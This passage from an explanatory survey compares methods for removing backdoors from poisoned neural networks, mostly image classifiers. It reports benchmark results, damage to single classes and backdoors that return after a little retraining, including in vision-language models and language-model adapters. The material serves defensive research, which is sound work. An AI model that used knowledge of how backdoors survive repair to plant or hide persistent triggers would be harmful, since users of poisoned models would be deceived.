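| Input-aware | 90.49% / 91.01% | 89.43% / 2.68% | 88.07% / 3.17% |

Knowing the target label made the most difference for the Trojan and blended attacks. For WaNet, the variant without the label was better on both measures. That variant takes longer when there are many classes, with 100 passes through the data on CIFAR-100 compared with 30 on CIFAR-10.

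PGBD can also use a trusted model trained for a different purpose. It maps the prototypes into the feature space of DINO, a large public image model, and calculates the directions there. This option preserved more accuracy but removed slightly less of the backdoor, and it assumes that DINO is clean.

Amula and colleagues tested both versions on all-to-all attacks, and gave PGBD the attacker's mapping from source classes to target classes. PGBD left ASRs of 1.75% for BadNets, 5.26% for Trojan and 3.56% for blended, while NT-PGBD left 1.04%, 10.48% and 5.30%. Amula and colleagues say that NT-PGBD does better on these attacks, but its ASR was lower only for BadNets. Still, NT-PGBD worked against attacks with ten targets without being given any of them.

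NT-ML doesn't need to know the attacker's target label. The "non-target" labels in its full name are all the labels except the one recorded for each image. The method should therefore also work with several targets, but Huo and Wolter tested only one target per model.

The table sets the main methods against the three requirements. Image counts are for CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean data in tests | Reference model | Target label |
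|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 10% of the training set | None | Inferred by scanning every label |
| I-BAU | 5,000 images; 100 in one test | None | Not needed |
| SAU | 2,500 images | Frozen copy of the poisoned model | Not needed |
| BI-BAU | 2,500 images | The poisoned model | Optional |
| ANP | 500 images; 50 in some tests | None | Not needed |
| FT-SAM | 2,500 images; 500 in some tests | None | Not needed |
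| Neural Polarizer | As few as 50 images | None; the poisoned network stays in use with an added layer | Guessed for each image |
| RNP | 500 images | Unlearned copy of the poisoned model | Not needed |
| TSBD | 2,500 images | Unlearned copy of the poisoned model | Not needed |
| ULRL | 500 images | Unlearned copy of the poisoned model | Not needed, but probably relies on few targets |
| NAD | 2,500 images | Fine-tuned copy of the poisoned model | Not needed |
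| D3 | 2,500 images | The poisoned model's original weights | Not needed |
| Latent-change reconstruction | 2,500 images; 500 in one test | None | Inferred; assumes one target |
| PGBD | 2,500 images | Optional large public model | Given, or inferred with Neural Cleanse |
| NT-PGBD | 2,500 images | Optional large public model | Not needed |
| NT-ML | 2,500 images and the full poisoned dataset | Two networks that teach each other | Not needed |

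## Results by type of attack

Most of the results so far come from each method's own paper, and those papers use different models, attacks and settings. A fairer comparison runs every repair on the same poisoned models. Wei and colleagues did this in 2023, when they compared SAU with six other defences on a PreAct-ResNet18 with 10% poisoning and 5% clean data. They took the settings for the other defences from BackdoorBench. The table gives ASRs after repair, with CIFAR-10 first and Tiny ImageNet second:

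| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | ANP | I-BAU | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.27% / 0.10% | 4.88% / 0.00% | 1.21% / 98.31% | 1.53% / 0.53% |
| Blended | 99.92% / 93.21% | 84.88% / 6.11% | 13.99% / 92.96% | 6.14% / 0.06% |
| LF | 1.41% / 85.56% | 39.99% / 62.30% | 21.83% / 88.04% | 4.18% / 0.97% |
| Input-aware | 0.76% / 0.09% | 1.32% / 0.00% | 63.36% / 56.12% | 1.27% / 0.33% |

Every model started with an ASR above 95%. Only SAU had a low ASR in all eight tests. ANP's low ASRs on Tiny ImageNet came with a large drop in accuracy, from about 56% to between 35.39% and 45.69%. SAU kept accuracy above 50%.

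Two larger projects have followed. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 11,492 tests, which cover about three-quarters of the possible combinations of 12 attacks, 16 defences, five poisoning rates, four architectures and four datasets. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences and five attacks, on datasets as large as ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

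Neither project provides much evidence on two-stage methods. The BackdoorBench code includes RNP and SAU, but Wu and colleagues discuss results only for older methods such as ANP and I-BAU. Abad and colleagues used I-BAU to repair models and BaDExpert, a detector by Xie and colleagues, to filter out triggered inputs. Abad and colleagues used Neural Cleanse and BAN, which adds adversarial noise to neurons, only to detect poisoned models. They did not test SAU, ANP, RNP, EBYD or TSBD.

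### Fixed patches

BadNets is the easiest attack to remove. All four methods in the table cut its ASR below 5% on CIFAR-10, and Wu and colleagues found that most defences can eliminate it. Its trigger is a small patch, which suits both Neural Cleanse's search for a small mask and I-BAU's search for one shared perturbation.

The search doesn't have to find the exact patch. Wu and colleagues planted a backdoor with a patch in one position and tested the model with the patch in another. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor planted with a patch in the top-left corner also responded to one in the top-right corner, but not to one in either bottom corner. This helps explain why an approximate patch can work. On CIFAR-100, however, patches in the same row as the original had no such advantage.

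I-BAU's failure on Tiny ImageNet is harder to explain. A patch is close to the single added pattern that I-BAU assumes, but the ASR after repair was still 98.31%. Neural Cleanse cut the ASR of the same attack to 0.10%, so the backdoor wasn't hard to find. One possible reason for the difference is that Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that produces each label, while I-BAU only searches for one that raises the loss on the true labels. With 200 classes, there are many ways to raise that loss without using the backdoor.

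Image size may also matter. Tiny ImageNet images are 64 × 64 pixels, so a patch that covers the same share of the picture has four times as many pixels as on CIFAR-10 and twice the ℓ2 norm. A search long enough for CIFAR-10 could stop too early on Tiny ImageNet.

### Patterns that cover the whole image

The blended trigger is one of the oldest and simplest, but also one of the hardest to remove. Wu and colleagues found low defence effectiveness ratings against it on all four datasets.

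Neural Cleanse relies on the target label having an unusually small trigger, but the blended attack's trigger is a picture spread over the whole image. In Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, Neural Cleanse left the blended model's accuracy and ASR unchanged, probably because it flagged no label and so made no repair. LF's trigger also covers the whole image, but Neural Cleanse cut its ASR to 1.41% on CIFAR-10. The LF backdoor may have responded to a smaller pattern that the search could find.

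I-BAU and SAU did better against the blended trigger on CIFAR-10, as expected from their assumptions. If α is 0.1, blending changes no pixel value by more than 0.1, which is within SAU's limit of 0.2. Every image also receives the same faint picture, so the change is similar from one image to the next, which suits I-BAU's shared perturbation.

ANP left the blended trigger with an ASR of 84.88%, far worse than in Wu and Wang's own tests. The settings could explain much of the gap. Wu and colleagues varied one important setting for each defence on models with BadNets and blended backdoors. ANP's pruning setting very strongly affected both accuracy and ASR, while I-BAU's setting had little effect on either.

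The curvature of the loss on triggered images may also help explain why some backdoors are harder to remove. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights hardly affect the backdoor. Wu and colleagues found flat minima for LF and SIG, and sharp ones for BadNets, WaNet, SSBA and the input-aware attack. This fits several of Wei and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, where Fine-Pruning left an ASR of 98.97% for LF but only 1.09% for WaNet. SSBA is an exception, because Fine-Pruning left an ASR of 83.50% despite the sharp minimum.

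### Warped images

On CIFAR-10, most defences removed WaNet. ANP reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 2.22% and Neural Cleanse reduced it to 7.53%. SAU's average over all seven attacks implies that it left an ASR of less than 3%, but it failed on Tiny ImageNet.

Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the warp. The largest change to any pixel value in an image, averaged over the images, was 0.172 on CIFAR-10 and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet. SAU searches only for changes of up to 0.2, so the typical warp on Tiny ImageNet was outside its search range.

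Results for methods without this limit support the explanation. Neural Cleanse, which can overwrite a pixel completely, reduced the ASR of the same attack to 0.23%, with an accuracy of 53.33%. ANP, which disturbs neurons instead of pixels, reduced the ASR to 0.07%, but accuracy fell to 36.16%.

But SAU did remove BadNets patches that exceeded the limit. Perturbations within the limit may imitate a patch more easily than they can imitate a warp, which moves the edges of every object in the picture.

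The CIFAR-10 results probably make WaNet look easier to remove than it is. Wei and colleagues used BackdoorBench's attack settings, which leave WaNet and input-aware models under-trained, so further training on clean data probably changes their weights more. This may be why Fine-Pruning worked well against these two attacks but barely affected the blended backdoor.

### Sample-specific triggers

Against the input-aware attack, SAU's separate perturbations should substitute for the trigger better than I-BAU's shared one. The 2023 results on CIFAR-10 fit this prediction, with an ASR of 63.36% for I-BAU and 1.27% for SAU.

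SSBA, the other sample-specific attack, doesn't fit this prediction. I-BAU's accuracy and effectiveness rating on SSBA imply an ASR of only about 2.2%. ANP had the opposite pattern, with an ASR of 1.32% on the input-aware attack and 60.17% on SSBA. Knowing whether a trigger varies between images is therefore not enough to predict which repair will work. SSBA's triggers may be more alike than those of the input-aware attack.

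A change of protocol can also reverse the result. In September 2026, Song and colleagues reported an ASR of 1.14% for I-BAU against the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, with a loss of only 1.11 points in accuracy. They saved the model after 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 rounds of repair, measured the ASR of each version, and chose the most accurate of those with an ASR of 10% or less.

A real defender can't measure ASR. Suppose three saved models have accuracies of 90%, 89% and 88%, and ASRs of 60%, 8% and 2%. Song and colleagues' rule would choose the second, but a defender who could see only the accuracies would probably choose the first, where the backdoor still works on most images.

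Song and colleagues repeated the repair three times with different clean images, but the figure of 1.14% is the average of only two runs. In the excluded run, no saved model had an ASR of 10% or less. On CIFAR-100, I-BAU never met this threshold against WaNet on a PreAct-ResNet18 or against the input-aware attack on a VGG19.

In Wei and colleagues' tests, NAD cut the input-aware attack's ASR to 1.68% on CIFAR-10, but in Song and colleagues' main tests, neither NAD nor ordinary fine-tuning ever brought it down to 10% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or GTSRB. The two teams trained their poisoned models differently and used different versions of ResNet-18, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

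### SIG and label-consistent attacks

In Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test of the SIG attack, the ASR was 1.28% after I-BAU, 1.67% after SAU and 36.42% after ANP. Neural Cleanse again changed nothing, so the ASR stayed at 98.27%.

SIG's stripes are a fixed pattern over the whole image, so they suit I-BAU's search. After I-BAU or SAU was applied, the stripes rarely produced the attacker's target label, but the models classified only 55.19% (I-BAU) and 57.96% (SAU) of striped images correctly.

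CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so poisoning 10% of the training set with SIG means adding stripes to every image in the target class. The model therefore never saw an unstriped example of that class during training. Its accuracy before repair was 84.48%, compared with 90.67% to 93.47% for the other six attacks, probably because it failed to recognise many target-class images without stripes.

On the more heavily poisoned SIG models, I-BAU raised accuracy from 84.48% to 85.85%, SAU to 88.56% and NAD to 90.02%. In Song and colleagues' experiments, SIG affected only half of the target class, and accuracy before repair was 94.69%. This suggests that some of these gains come from learning the target class properly for the first time.

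Song and colleagues also provide some of the few shared results for a two-stage method on clean-label attacks. They gave RNP and feature shift tuning (FST), the method from Min and colleagues, 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images:

| Attack | ASR before | RNP: ASR / change in accuracy | FST: ASR / change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 99.92% | 9.25% / −2.05 points | 0.36% / −0.40 points |
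| SIG | 98.08% | 1.52% / −0.01 points | 1.70% / −0.78 points |

RNP can therefore remove a clean-label backdoor. But Song and colleagues again used the measured ASR to choose among saved models, which for RNP included models pruned at 19 thresholds. A defender without the trigger could easily choose a worse threshold. RNP failed against SIG in Lin and colleagues' tests.

### Narcissus and AdvDoor

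Abad and colleagues included two more recent attacks: Narcissus, which is clean-label, and AdvDoor, whose trigger is a universal perturbation designed to mislead the model. These are the average ASRs before any defence:

| Model | Narcissus, CIFAR-100 | AdvDoor, CIFAR-100 | Narcissus, ImageNet-1K | AdvDoor, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 82.39% | 99.96% | 0.99% | 0.02% |
| ResNet-18 | 83.96% | 99.22% | 0.72% | 0.02% |
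| VGG-19 | 61.29% | 99.73% | 1.72% | 0.07% |
| ViT-B/16 | 47.19% | 95.76% | 0.22% | 0.00% |

Neither Narcissus nor AdvDoor worked on ImageNet-1K or on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A low ASR after repair on either dataset would therefore not be evidence that a defence works, which leaves CIFAR-100 as the only useful test of the three. The small size of each class helps to explain why Narcissus failed on ImageNet-1K. Narcissus is a clean-label attack, so it can alter only images from the target class, which make up about 0.1% of ImageNet-1K and 1% of CIFAR-100. This limit doesn't apply to AdvDoor, which changes the labels of its poisoned images.

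On CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse, BAN and a third detector could identify models with successful AdvDoor backdoors but not those with successful Narcissus backdoors. These detectors are likely to find patterns like AdvDoor's trigger. Abad and colleagues describe Narcissus's trigger as semantically integrated. If the model responds to it partly through normal features of the target class, there is less unusual behaviour for a detector to find.

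Removing Narcissus also reduced accuracy, and the defences with the lowest ASRs brought it below 10% on CIFAR-100. The best compromise was Trap and Replace, which left an ASR of about 22% and an accuracy of about 53%. Trap and Replace works during training, so it can't help someone who receives a finished model.

These experiments provide little evidence about how well other minimax and two-stage repairs would work against Narcissus. Repairs that achieve a low ASR against SIG or the label-consistent attack may not do so against Narcissus, because those attacks use different triggers.

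### Poisoning rates and repeated runs

More poisoned examples make a backdoor stronger, but they can also make it easier to remove. Wu and colleagues tested poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10% on CIFAR-10. With fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse, the remaining ASR often rose and then fell as the poisoning rate increased.

Their explanation starts with how well the poisoned model fits the clean images used for repair. At 5% poisoning, one model classified 99% of these images correctly before repair, so fine-tuning changed it little. At 10%, only 92% were classified correctly, and the extra errors led to larger changes in the network. This supports Min and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning worked at 10% but failed at 5%. Results reported only at 10% poisoning can therefore overstate how well methods that rely on fine-tuning work.

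ANP and I-BAU did well at all five poisoning rates, except against a few attacks. Wu and colleagues suggest that a stronger backdoor makes the responsible neurons and harmful perturbations easier to find. Against SIG, for instance, ANP pruned 328 neurons at 5% and 466 at 10%.

The result of a single run can also be misleading. Abad and colleagues ran defences ten times on a CIFAR-100 model with a BadNets trigger and 0.5% poisoning. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied widely for more than half. A defender would see only the stable accuracy and could assume the repair was equally reliable.

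### Larger datasets

Most published tests use small, simple images. Abad and colleagues found that more than 73% of the defences they reviewed had been evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of papers used ImageNet-1K. Their experiments suggest that the choice of dataset matters a great deal for I-BAU.

On MNIST, I-BAU often lowered ASR while preserving accuracy when the poisoning rate was 5% or less. Its results were much worse on the two larger datasets. The table gives averages over the attacks and models:

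| Poisoning rate | CIFAR-100: accuracy / ASR | ImageNet-1K: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no attack) | 39.6% / 0.6% | 1.2% / 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 39.4% / 24.6% | 2.1% / 0.1% |
| 1% | 40.2% / 24.6% | 2.1% / 0.9% |
| 5% | 38.6% / 25.9% | 1.7% / 4.4% |
| 20% | 38.2% / 26.2% | 1.0% / 0.3% |

Without an attack or a defence, average accuracy was about 80% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K. I-BAU therefore caused most of the accuracy loss even when there was no backdoor to remove. On ImageNet-1K, the models had lost almost all their ability to classify images, so the low ASRs don't indicate a successful repair.

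The same problem affects a score that Abad and colleagues use to measure consistency. For each experiment, they calculate how far a defence's ASR on each dataset is from its average across all the datasets, and average these distances. If the ASRs are 10%, 20% and 30%, the average is 20% and the score is (10 + 0 + 10) / 3, or about 6.7 points. I-BAU had one of the best scores, but a method that ruins every model can also have a consistently low ASR.

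Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they say probably made several methods look worse than they are. A defender would notice that accuracy had fallen to 1% or 2% and try a gentler repair. Song and colleagues instead used the trigger to pick the best version. A defender's results should usually fall between the two papers' results, because a defender can use clean images to detect a ruined model but not a surviving backdoor.

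On CIFAR-100, NAD kept more accuracy than I-BAU, with 61.8% to 65.1% for the attacked models, and left ASRs between 20.5% and 33.2%. On ImageNet-1K its accuracy was 0.1%, the level of random guessing. BaDExpert preserved accuracy on both datasets but left average ASRs between 57.3% and 98.7%. Meta-Sift was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K, with an accuracy of about 71% and an ASR of at most 1.4%. It selects clean examples from the training data, so it can't repair a finished model.

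In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues found a similar drop for ANP, which worked well on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB but much less well on Tiny ImageNet. They also found that the correct label is harder to restore when a dataset has many classes. Among triggered images that no longer received the target label, most received their true label on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but many received another wrong label on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. In Wei and colleagues' tests, SAU cut the blended trigger's ASR to 0.06% on Tiny ImageNet, but the model classified only 25.27% of triggered images correctly.

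### Vision transformers

Architecture affects the attack as well as the repair. A vision transformer divides an image into small patches and compares them with one another, whereas a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the image. On CIFAR-100, the blended trigger had an average ASR of 99.46% on ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, but 37.02% to 51.24% on Abad and colleagues' three convolutional networks.

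Many defences did worst on ViT-B/16 in the CIFAR-100 tests. Trap and Replace, for example, left an average ASR of about 7% on DenseNet-121 but about 51% on ViT-B/16. On MNIST, several defences also sharply reduced the transformer's accuracy but not that of the convolutional networks. On ImageNet-1K, I-BAU severely damaged models of all four architectures, not only the transformer.

Some pruning methods need changes before they can work on a transformer. Wu and colleagues note that ANP relies on information from batch-normalisation layers, which standard vision transformers don't have. A defender could use Wu and Wang's original formula and perturb the weights directly, but the CIFAR-10 results for ANP come from convolutional networks and may not hold for transformers. BackdoorBench includes ViT-B/16, but its detailed comparison of architectures covers only convolutional networks.

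## What attack success rate and overall accuracy leave out

Overall accuracy can hide a large loss on a single class. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, D3 cut the input-aware attack's ASR to 0.05% on CIFAR-100 and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but in each of three runs the model became 24 to 26 points less accurate on one of its 100 classes. A low ASR can also be misleading, because the backdoor may respond to its trigger again after a little retraining.

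### Damage to single classes

Song and colleagues set out to find damage of this kind. They planted BadNets, WaNet and input-aware backdoors in models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, and repaired each model with fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD, ANP, I-BAU and D3. They chose among the saved versions of each repair by ASR and overall accuracy, and only then looked at individual classes. Three measures describe what they found:

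- **Class-wise loss** is max(0, accuracy before repair − accuracy after repair) for one class. A gain counts as zero.
- **Worst-class loss** is the largest class-wise loss.
- **Tail loss** is the average class-wise loss over the worst-hit 20% of classes, which means 2 classes on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100.

Suppose a model has 20 classes. If one class loses 30 points and the rest lose nothing, the worst-class loss is 30 and the tail loss, averaged over the four worst classes, is 30 / 4 = 7.5. If four classes lose 30, 28, 26 and 24 points, the worst-class loss is still 30, but the tail loss is 27.

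Overall accuracy can hide a large loss of accuracy in a single class. With 100 equally large classes, a loss of 52 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by just 0.52 points. Gains in other classes can also offset the loss, so if another class gains 52 points, overall accuracy doesn't change.

Both effects appear in the ANP repair mentioned earlier, which lowered a CIFAR-100 BadNets model's accuracy by 1.91 points overall and by 52 points on its target class. The 20 worst-hit classes lost an average of 12.43 points, which alone would lower overall accuracy by 2.49 points. Gains in other classes must therefore have offset at least 0.58 points of that loss.

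These are some of the other results, with all changes and losses in percentage points:

| Repair | Dataset and attack | ASR after | Change in overall accuracy | Tail loss | Worst-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | CIFAR-100, input-aware | 0.05% | +0.72 | 11.13 | 25.00 |
| I-BAU | GTSRB, input-aware | 0.85% | +0.69 | 6.60 | 25.19 |
| ANP | CIFAR-100, WaNet | 2.27% | +2.20 | 4.32 | 16.67 |
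| Fine-tuning | CIFAR-100, WaNet | 8.99% | +1.98 | 3.27 | 9.00 |
| RNP | CIFAR-10, label-consistent | 9.25% | −2.05 | 11.35 | 13.80 |

Some GTSRB classes have far more test images than others, so a loss in a small class barely affects overall accuracy. This imbalance isn't the main reason for the I-BAU result, because average accuracy still rose by 0.14 points when Song and colleagues gave every class equal weight.

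Some of the worst-class losses are probably due to chance. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so a few changed predictions can shift a class's accuracy by several points, and the largest drop among 100 classes can be sizable even if the repair harms no class in particular. The smallest worst-class loss in the main CIFAR-100 tests was 9 points. Applying the same repairs to models without a backdoor would show how much of the loss would occur anyway. Chance can't explain ANP's 52-point loss, and the target class lost the most accuracy in all three runs.

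In 36 of 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target class was never the worst hit, even though a repair teaches the model to predict that class less often. On GTSRB with WaNet, the target class lost no accuracy under any of the six repairs, while the worst-hit class lost between 5.33 and 16.39 points.

The target class is still at greater risk than the others. It was the worst hit at least once in 12 of the 48 combinations, compared with about 6 expected if the worst-hit class were random. Five of the 12 involved ANP, and in those five the target was the worst hit in every run.

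Different repairs also damage different classes. Song and colleagues compared the worst-hit 20% of classes for each pair of repairs, dividing the number of classes in both groups by the number in at least one. The median was 0.22, which on CIFAR-100 would mean that two groups of 20 classes share about seven. A defender therefore can't rely on a fixed list of vulnerable classes.

A defender can measure these losses without the trigger, but needs more clean data than most repairs need. A set of 2,500 CIFAR-100 images has about 25 per class, so one misclassified image lowers that class's accuracy by about four points. The repair also trains on those images, so accuracy on them will look too high. A reliable check needs separate labelled images, at least for the classes where errors would do the most harm.

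### Backdoors that return after a little retraining

Attack success rate (ASR) is low whether a repair suppresses a backdoor or removes it. A repair *suppresses* a backdoor if the trigger stops working but the weights still hold much of what the backdoor needs. It *removes* the backdoor if the repaired model is no closer to having one than a model that was never trained on poisoned data.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tried to tell the two apart by retraining repaired models. They made five passes over 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which between 1 and 10 were poisoned, depending on the attack. They kept the number low because too many, such as 10 for BadNets, would teach the backdoor even to a model that had never been poisoned.

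The two points of comparison were a model that had never been poisoned and one repaired by "exact purification", which trains the poisoned model on images carrying the real trigger with their correct labels. A defender couldn't do this without knowing the trigger, but it shows what a repair could achieve with perfect information.

The table gives ASR before and after retraining for ResNet-18 models with 5% poisoning. BTI-DBF is a repair that reconstructs the trigger, and Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) is Min and colleagues' own remedy, explained below:

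| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.57% → 0.20% | 0.90% → 8.12% | 0.61% → 1.26% | 0.81% → 1.33% |
| Exact purification | 0.94% → 1.08% | 3.37% → 4.93% | 0.53% → 2.47% | 0.52% → 0.41% |
| ANP | 4.24% → 100% | 0.30% → 54.93% | 0.44% → 82.74% | 0.92% → 97.92% |
| I-BAU | 1.61% → 100% | 5.77% → 100% | 1.63% → 93.99% | 2.49% → 99.29% |
| FT-SAM | 2.14% → 100% | 2.01% → 78.93% | 4.80% → 72.20% | 3.14% → 97.91% |
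| FST | 0.78% → 100% | 0.81% → 99.87% | 0.63% → 85.53% | 0.41% → 90.36% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.08% → 100% | 0.00% → 99.80% | 2.46% → 68.57% | 2.64% → 99.97% |
| PAM | 1.14% → 3.90% | 1.67% → 2.69% | 1.24% → 3.31% | 4.92% → 8.31% |

All these repairs would count as successes before retraining. After retraining, only PAM and exact purification still resembled the never-poisoned model. The failed repairs include FST, which several of the same researchers had proposed a year earlier.

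The pattern has exceptions. At 1% poisoning, retraining after ANP raised the blended trigger's ASR only from 0.29% to 0.82%. On ResNet-50, a larger network, retraining after I-BAU raised the ASR of BadNets only from 1.23% to 17.94%. Whether a backdoor survives therefore depends on the model and the attack as well as the repair method.

Other work from 2024, which Song and colleagues cite, also found that suppressed backdoors could be activated again.

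### Distance from the poisoned model

Min and colleagues explain these results by how far a repair moves the model away from its poisoned state. Let W₀ be the poisoned weights and W₁ the repaired ones. They measured ASR for mixtures of the two:

(1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

where t = 0 gives the poisoned model and t = 1 the repaired one.

In the earlier two-feature example, three training steps against the trigger moved the weights from (2, 4) to about (3.12, 2.89). The score of a triggered input from class +1, which is w₁ − w₂, rose from −2 to 0.23, so the trigger no longer works. Suppose another repair reaches (4, 1), where the score is 3. Both repairs have an ASR of zero. But in a weighted average of the repaired and poisoned weights, the backdoor returns when the poisoned weights make up just over 10% of the mix for the first repair, and more than 60% for the second.

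The real networks differed in a similar way. After exact purification, ASR stayed low until the poisoned weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. With the other existing repairs, ASR had typically passed 20% by the time they made up half. Retraining on a few poisoned images could therefore restore the backdoor in those models with a smaller change to their weights.

PAM tries to move the model further along this path. It works as follows:

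1. Use BTI-DBF to reconstruct triggered images, and give them their correct labels.
2. From the current weights W, take a temporary step of length ρ towards the poisoned weights: W̃ = W + ρ(W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at W̃ on the clean and reconstructed images.
4. Use this gradient to update W, and repeat.

The temporary step exposes weaknesses that don't show in the current model's predictions. At (3.12, 2.89) in the example, the loss on the triggered input is 0.585. A step of length 0.5 towards (2, 4) moves the model to about (2.76, 3.24), where the trigger works again and the loss is 0.960. The gradient there is about 39% larger than at the current point, so training keeps moving the model away from the backdoor after its predictions are correct.

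FT-SAM takes a similar temporary step, but in whichever direction raises the loss most. Combining sharpness-aware minimisation with BTI-DBF's reconstructed images didn't help, and ASR after retraining was between 92.01% and 100%. This supports the view that the direction of the step matters.

A larger ρ makes the model more resistant to retraining but less accurate. Against the blended trigger, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the ASR after retraining from 33.29% to 2.69%, while accuracy before retraining fell from 94.03% to 93.34%. At 0.9, the figures were 0.30% and 91.99%. Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ so that accuracy stays above a set level, such as 92%, but meeting that level doesn't show whether ρ is large enough to keep the ASR low after retraining.

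### Retests in 2026

In their paper on BI-BAU, Zhu and colleagues repeated the retraining test with ten attacks, including several whose backdoors share many features with the normal task. The table gives averages for ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, which had an accuracy of 90.32% before repair. The ideal repair again uses the real triggers:

| Repair | Accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after retraining |
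|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | 84.42% | 10.83% | 77.73% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.91% | 25.49% | 68.33% |
| RNP | 84.59% | 27.22% | 52.98% |
| ANP | 86.34% | 17.07% | 51.35% |
| PAM | 83.14% | 12.86% | 45.18% |
| BI-BAU, target unknown | 84.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% |
| Ideal repair | 87.35% | 0.44% | 10.04% |

SAU had one of the lowest attack success rates (ASRs) after repair but the highest after retraining, so ranking methods by ASR after repair, as is usual, can be badly misleading. RNP's ASR rose only from 0.66% to 1.66% for BadNets, but from 0.40% to 92.50% for SSBA. Part of RNP's average ASR after retraining comes from backdoors it never suppressed.

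PAM did much worse than in its original tests. Its ASR after retraining was 82.50% for Refool, 69.62% for SIG and 72.66% for Narcissus. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to PAM's dependence on BTI-DBF, which has difficulty reconstructing triggers when the backdoor and the normal task share features. That can't be the whole explanation, because PAM's ASR for BadNets was 58.10%, compared with 3.90% in Min and colleagues' test. ANP's ASR for BadNets fell from 100% in the earlier paper to 3.60%. The outcome of a retraining test depends on the details of its set-up.

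BI-BAU's resistance comes mainly from the terms in its objective that align the repair with the backdoor. In a smaller test on four attacks, ordinary adversarial training left an average ASR of 5.32%, which rose to 65.67% after retraining. With the alignment terms, ASR rose only from 3.00% to 6.82%, but accuracy was 4.3 points lower. The full method recovered most of that accuracy. Against two attacks designed to entangle the backdoor with the target class, BI-BAU's average ASR after retraining was only 7.70%, but accuracy fell by about 17.6 points.

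Zhu and colleagues also looked for traces of the backdoor inside the repaired models. Their score compares backdoor-related activations with those of the poisoned model, and a score near zero suggests that few traces remain. The scores often don't match the results of the retraining test. For BadNets, SAU and BI-BAU had similar scores of 0.17 and 0.15, but their ASRs after retraining were 96.90% and 3.60%. ANP scored much worse, at 0.62, yet its ASR after retraining was also 3.60%. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor is gone.

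*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found a similar problem in a model that answers questions about images. After Fine-Pruning or CLP, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR. ASR recovered much more slowly after the paper's own method, which removes suspicious directions from the weights. This shows that the method left less of the backdoor than pruning did, but it may still have left some, since the comparison didn't include a model that had never been poisoned.

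### What a test of removal has to measure

In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a model given the ideal repair, which trains on the real trigger, had an ASR of 70.80% for Refool after retraining. The repair may have left part of the backdoor behind, or any model may learn Refool quickly. Retraining a never-poisoned model on the same examples would show which explanation is right.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, made this comparison for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that users download to customise a language model. They retrained each model on five poisoned examples and measured ASR after every pass:

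| Model | ASR before | After one pass | After two passes | Loss in first pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model, no adapter | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
| Poisoned adapter, weights set to zero | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.266 |
| Poisoned adapter, one direction removed | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
| Adapter trained only on clean data | 0% | 0% | 41.7% | 3.020 |

After two passes, the clean language model had learned the backdoor as thoroughly as the repaired one, so a test at that point alone would have shown no difference. But the repaired adapter learned it faster, needing only one pass and starting with a much lower loss, which indicates that some of the backdoor remained. Versions of Fine-Pruning and ANP adapted to this setting also reached 100% ASR after one pass, even with settings that had reduced ASR to 0%. These percentages come from only 12 prompts, but the differences in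 loss support the same conclusion.

The second row shows the effect of complete removal. Setting the adapter's output weights to zero deletes everything the attacker added, along with everything useful in the adapter, and the resulting model learns the backdoor at almost exactly the same rate as the original model.

The last row shows that slower learning of a backdoor isn't better evidence that one was removed. The clean adapter learned the backdoor more slowly than the original model did, though neither had contained one before. When Fu and Gao randomly rotated the adapter's weights, keeping their overall size, ASR after two passes returned to 100%. The slower learning therefore came from what the adapter had learned about the normal task. A repair that slows learning in this way may be useful, but it could also hide the remains of a backdoor.

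Even a repaired model whose outputs match a clean model's can retain part of its backdoor. Zhu and colleagues define complete unlearning as giving the same outputs as a clean model on both clean and triggered inputs. Suppose a repair sets a backdoor unit's outgoing weights to zero but leaves its incoming weights alone. The unit no longer affects any output, so the model could meet this definition exactly. But the unit still activates on the trigger, and retraining only has to reconnect it to restore the backdoor.

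A test of backdoor removal should compare the repaired model with never-poisoned models of the same design that have undergone the same repair. It should measure how quickly each model learns the backdoor when trained on several different numbers of poisoned examples, checking after every pass through the training data. It should also compare how often each model labels triggered images correctly and how accurate it is on each class. If the repaired model's results fall within the normal variation among the clean models, the test has found no sign of the backdoor.

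Researchers can run this test on backdoors they planted themselves, but a defender with a single suspicious model usually can't and has to rely on how the repair method performed on other models.
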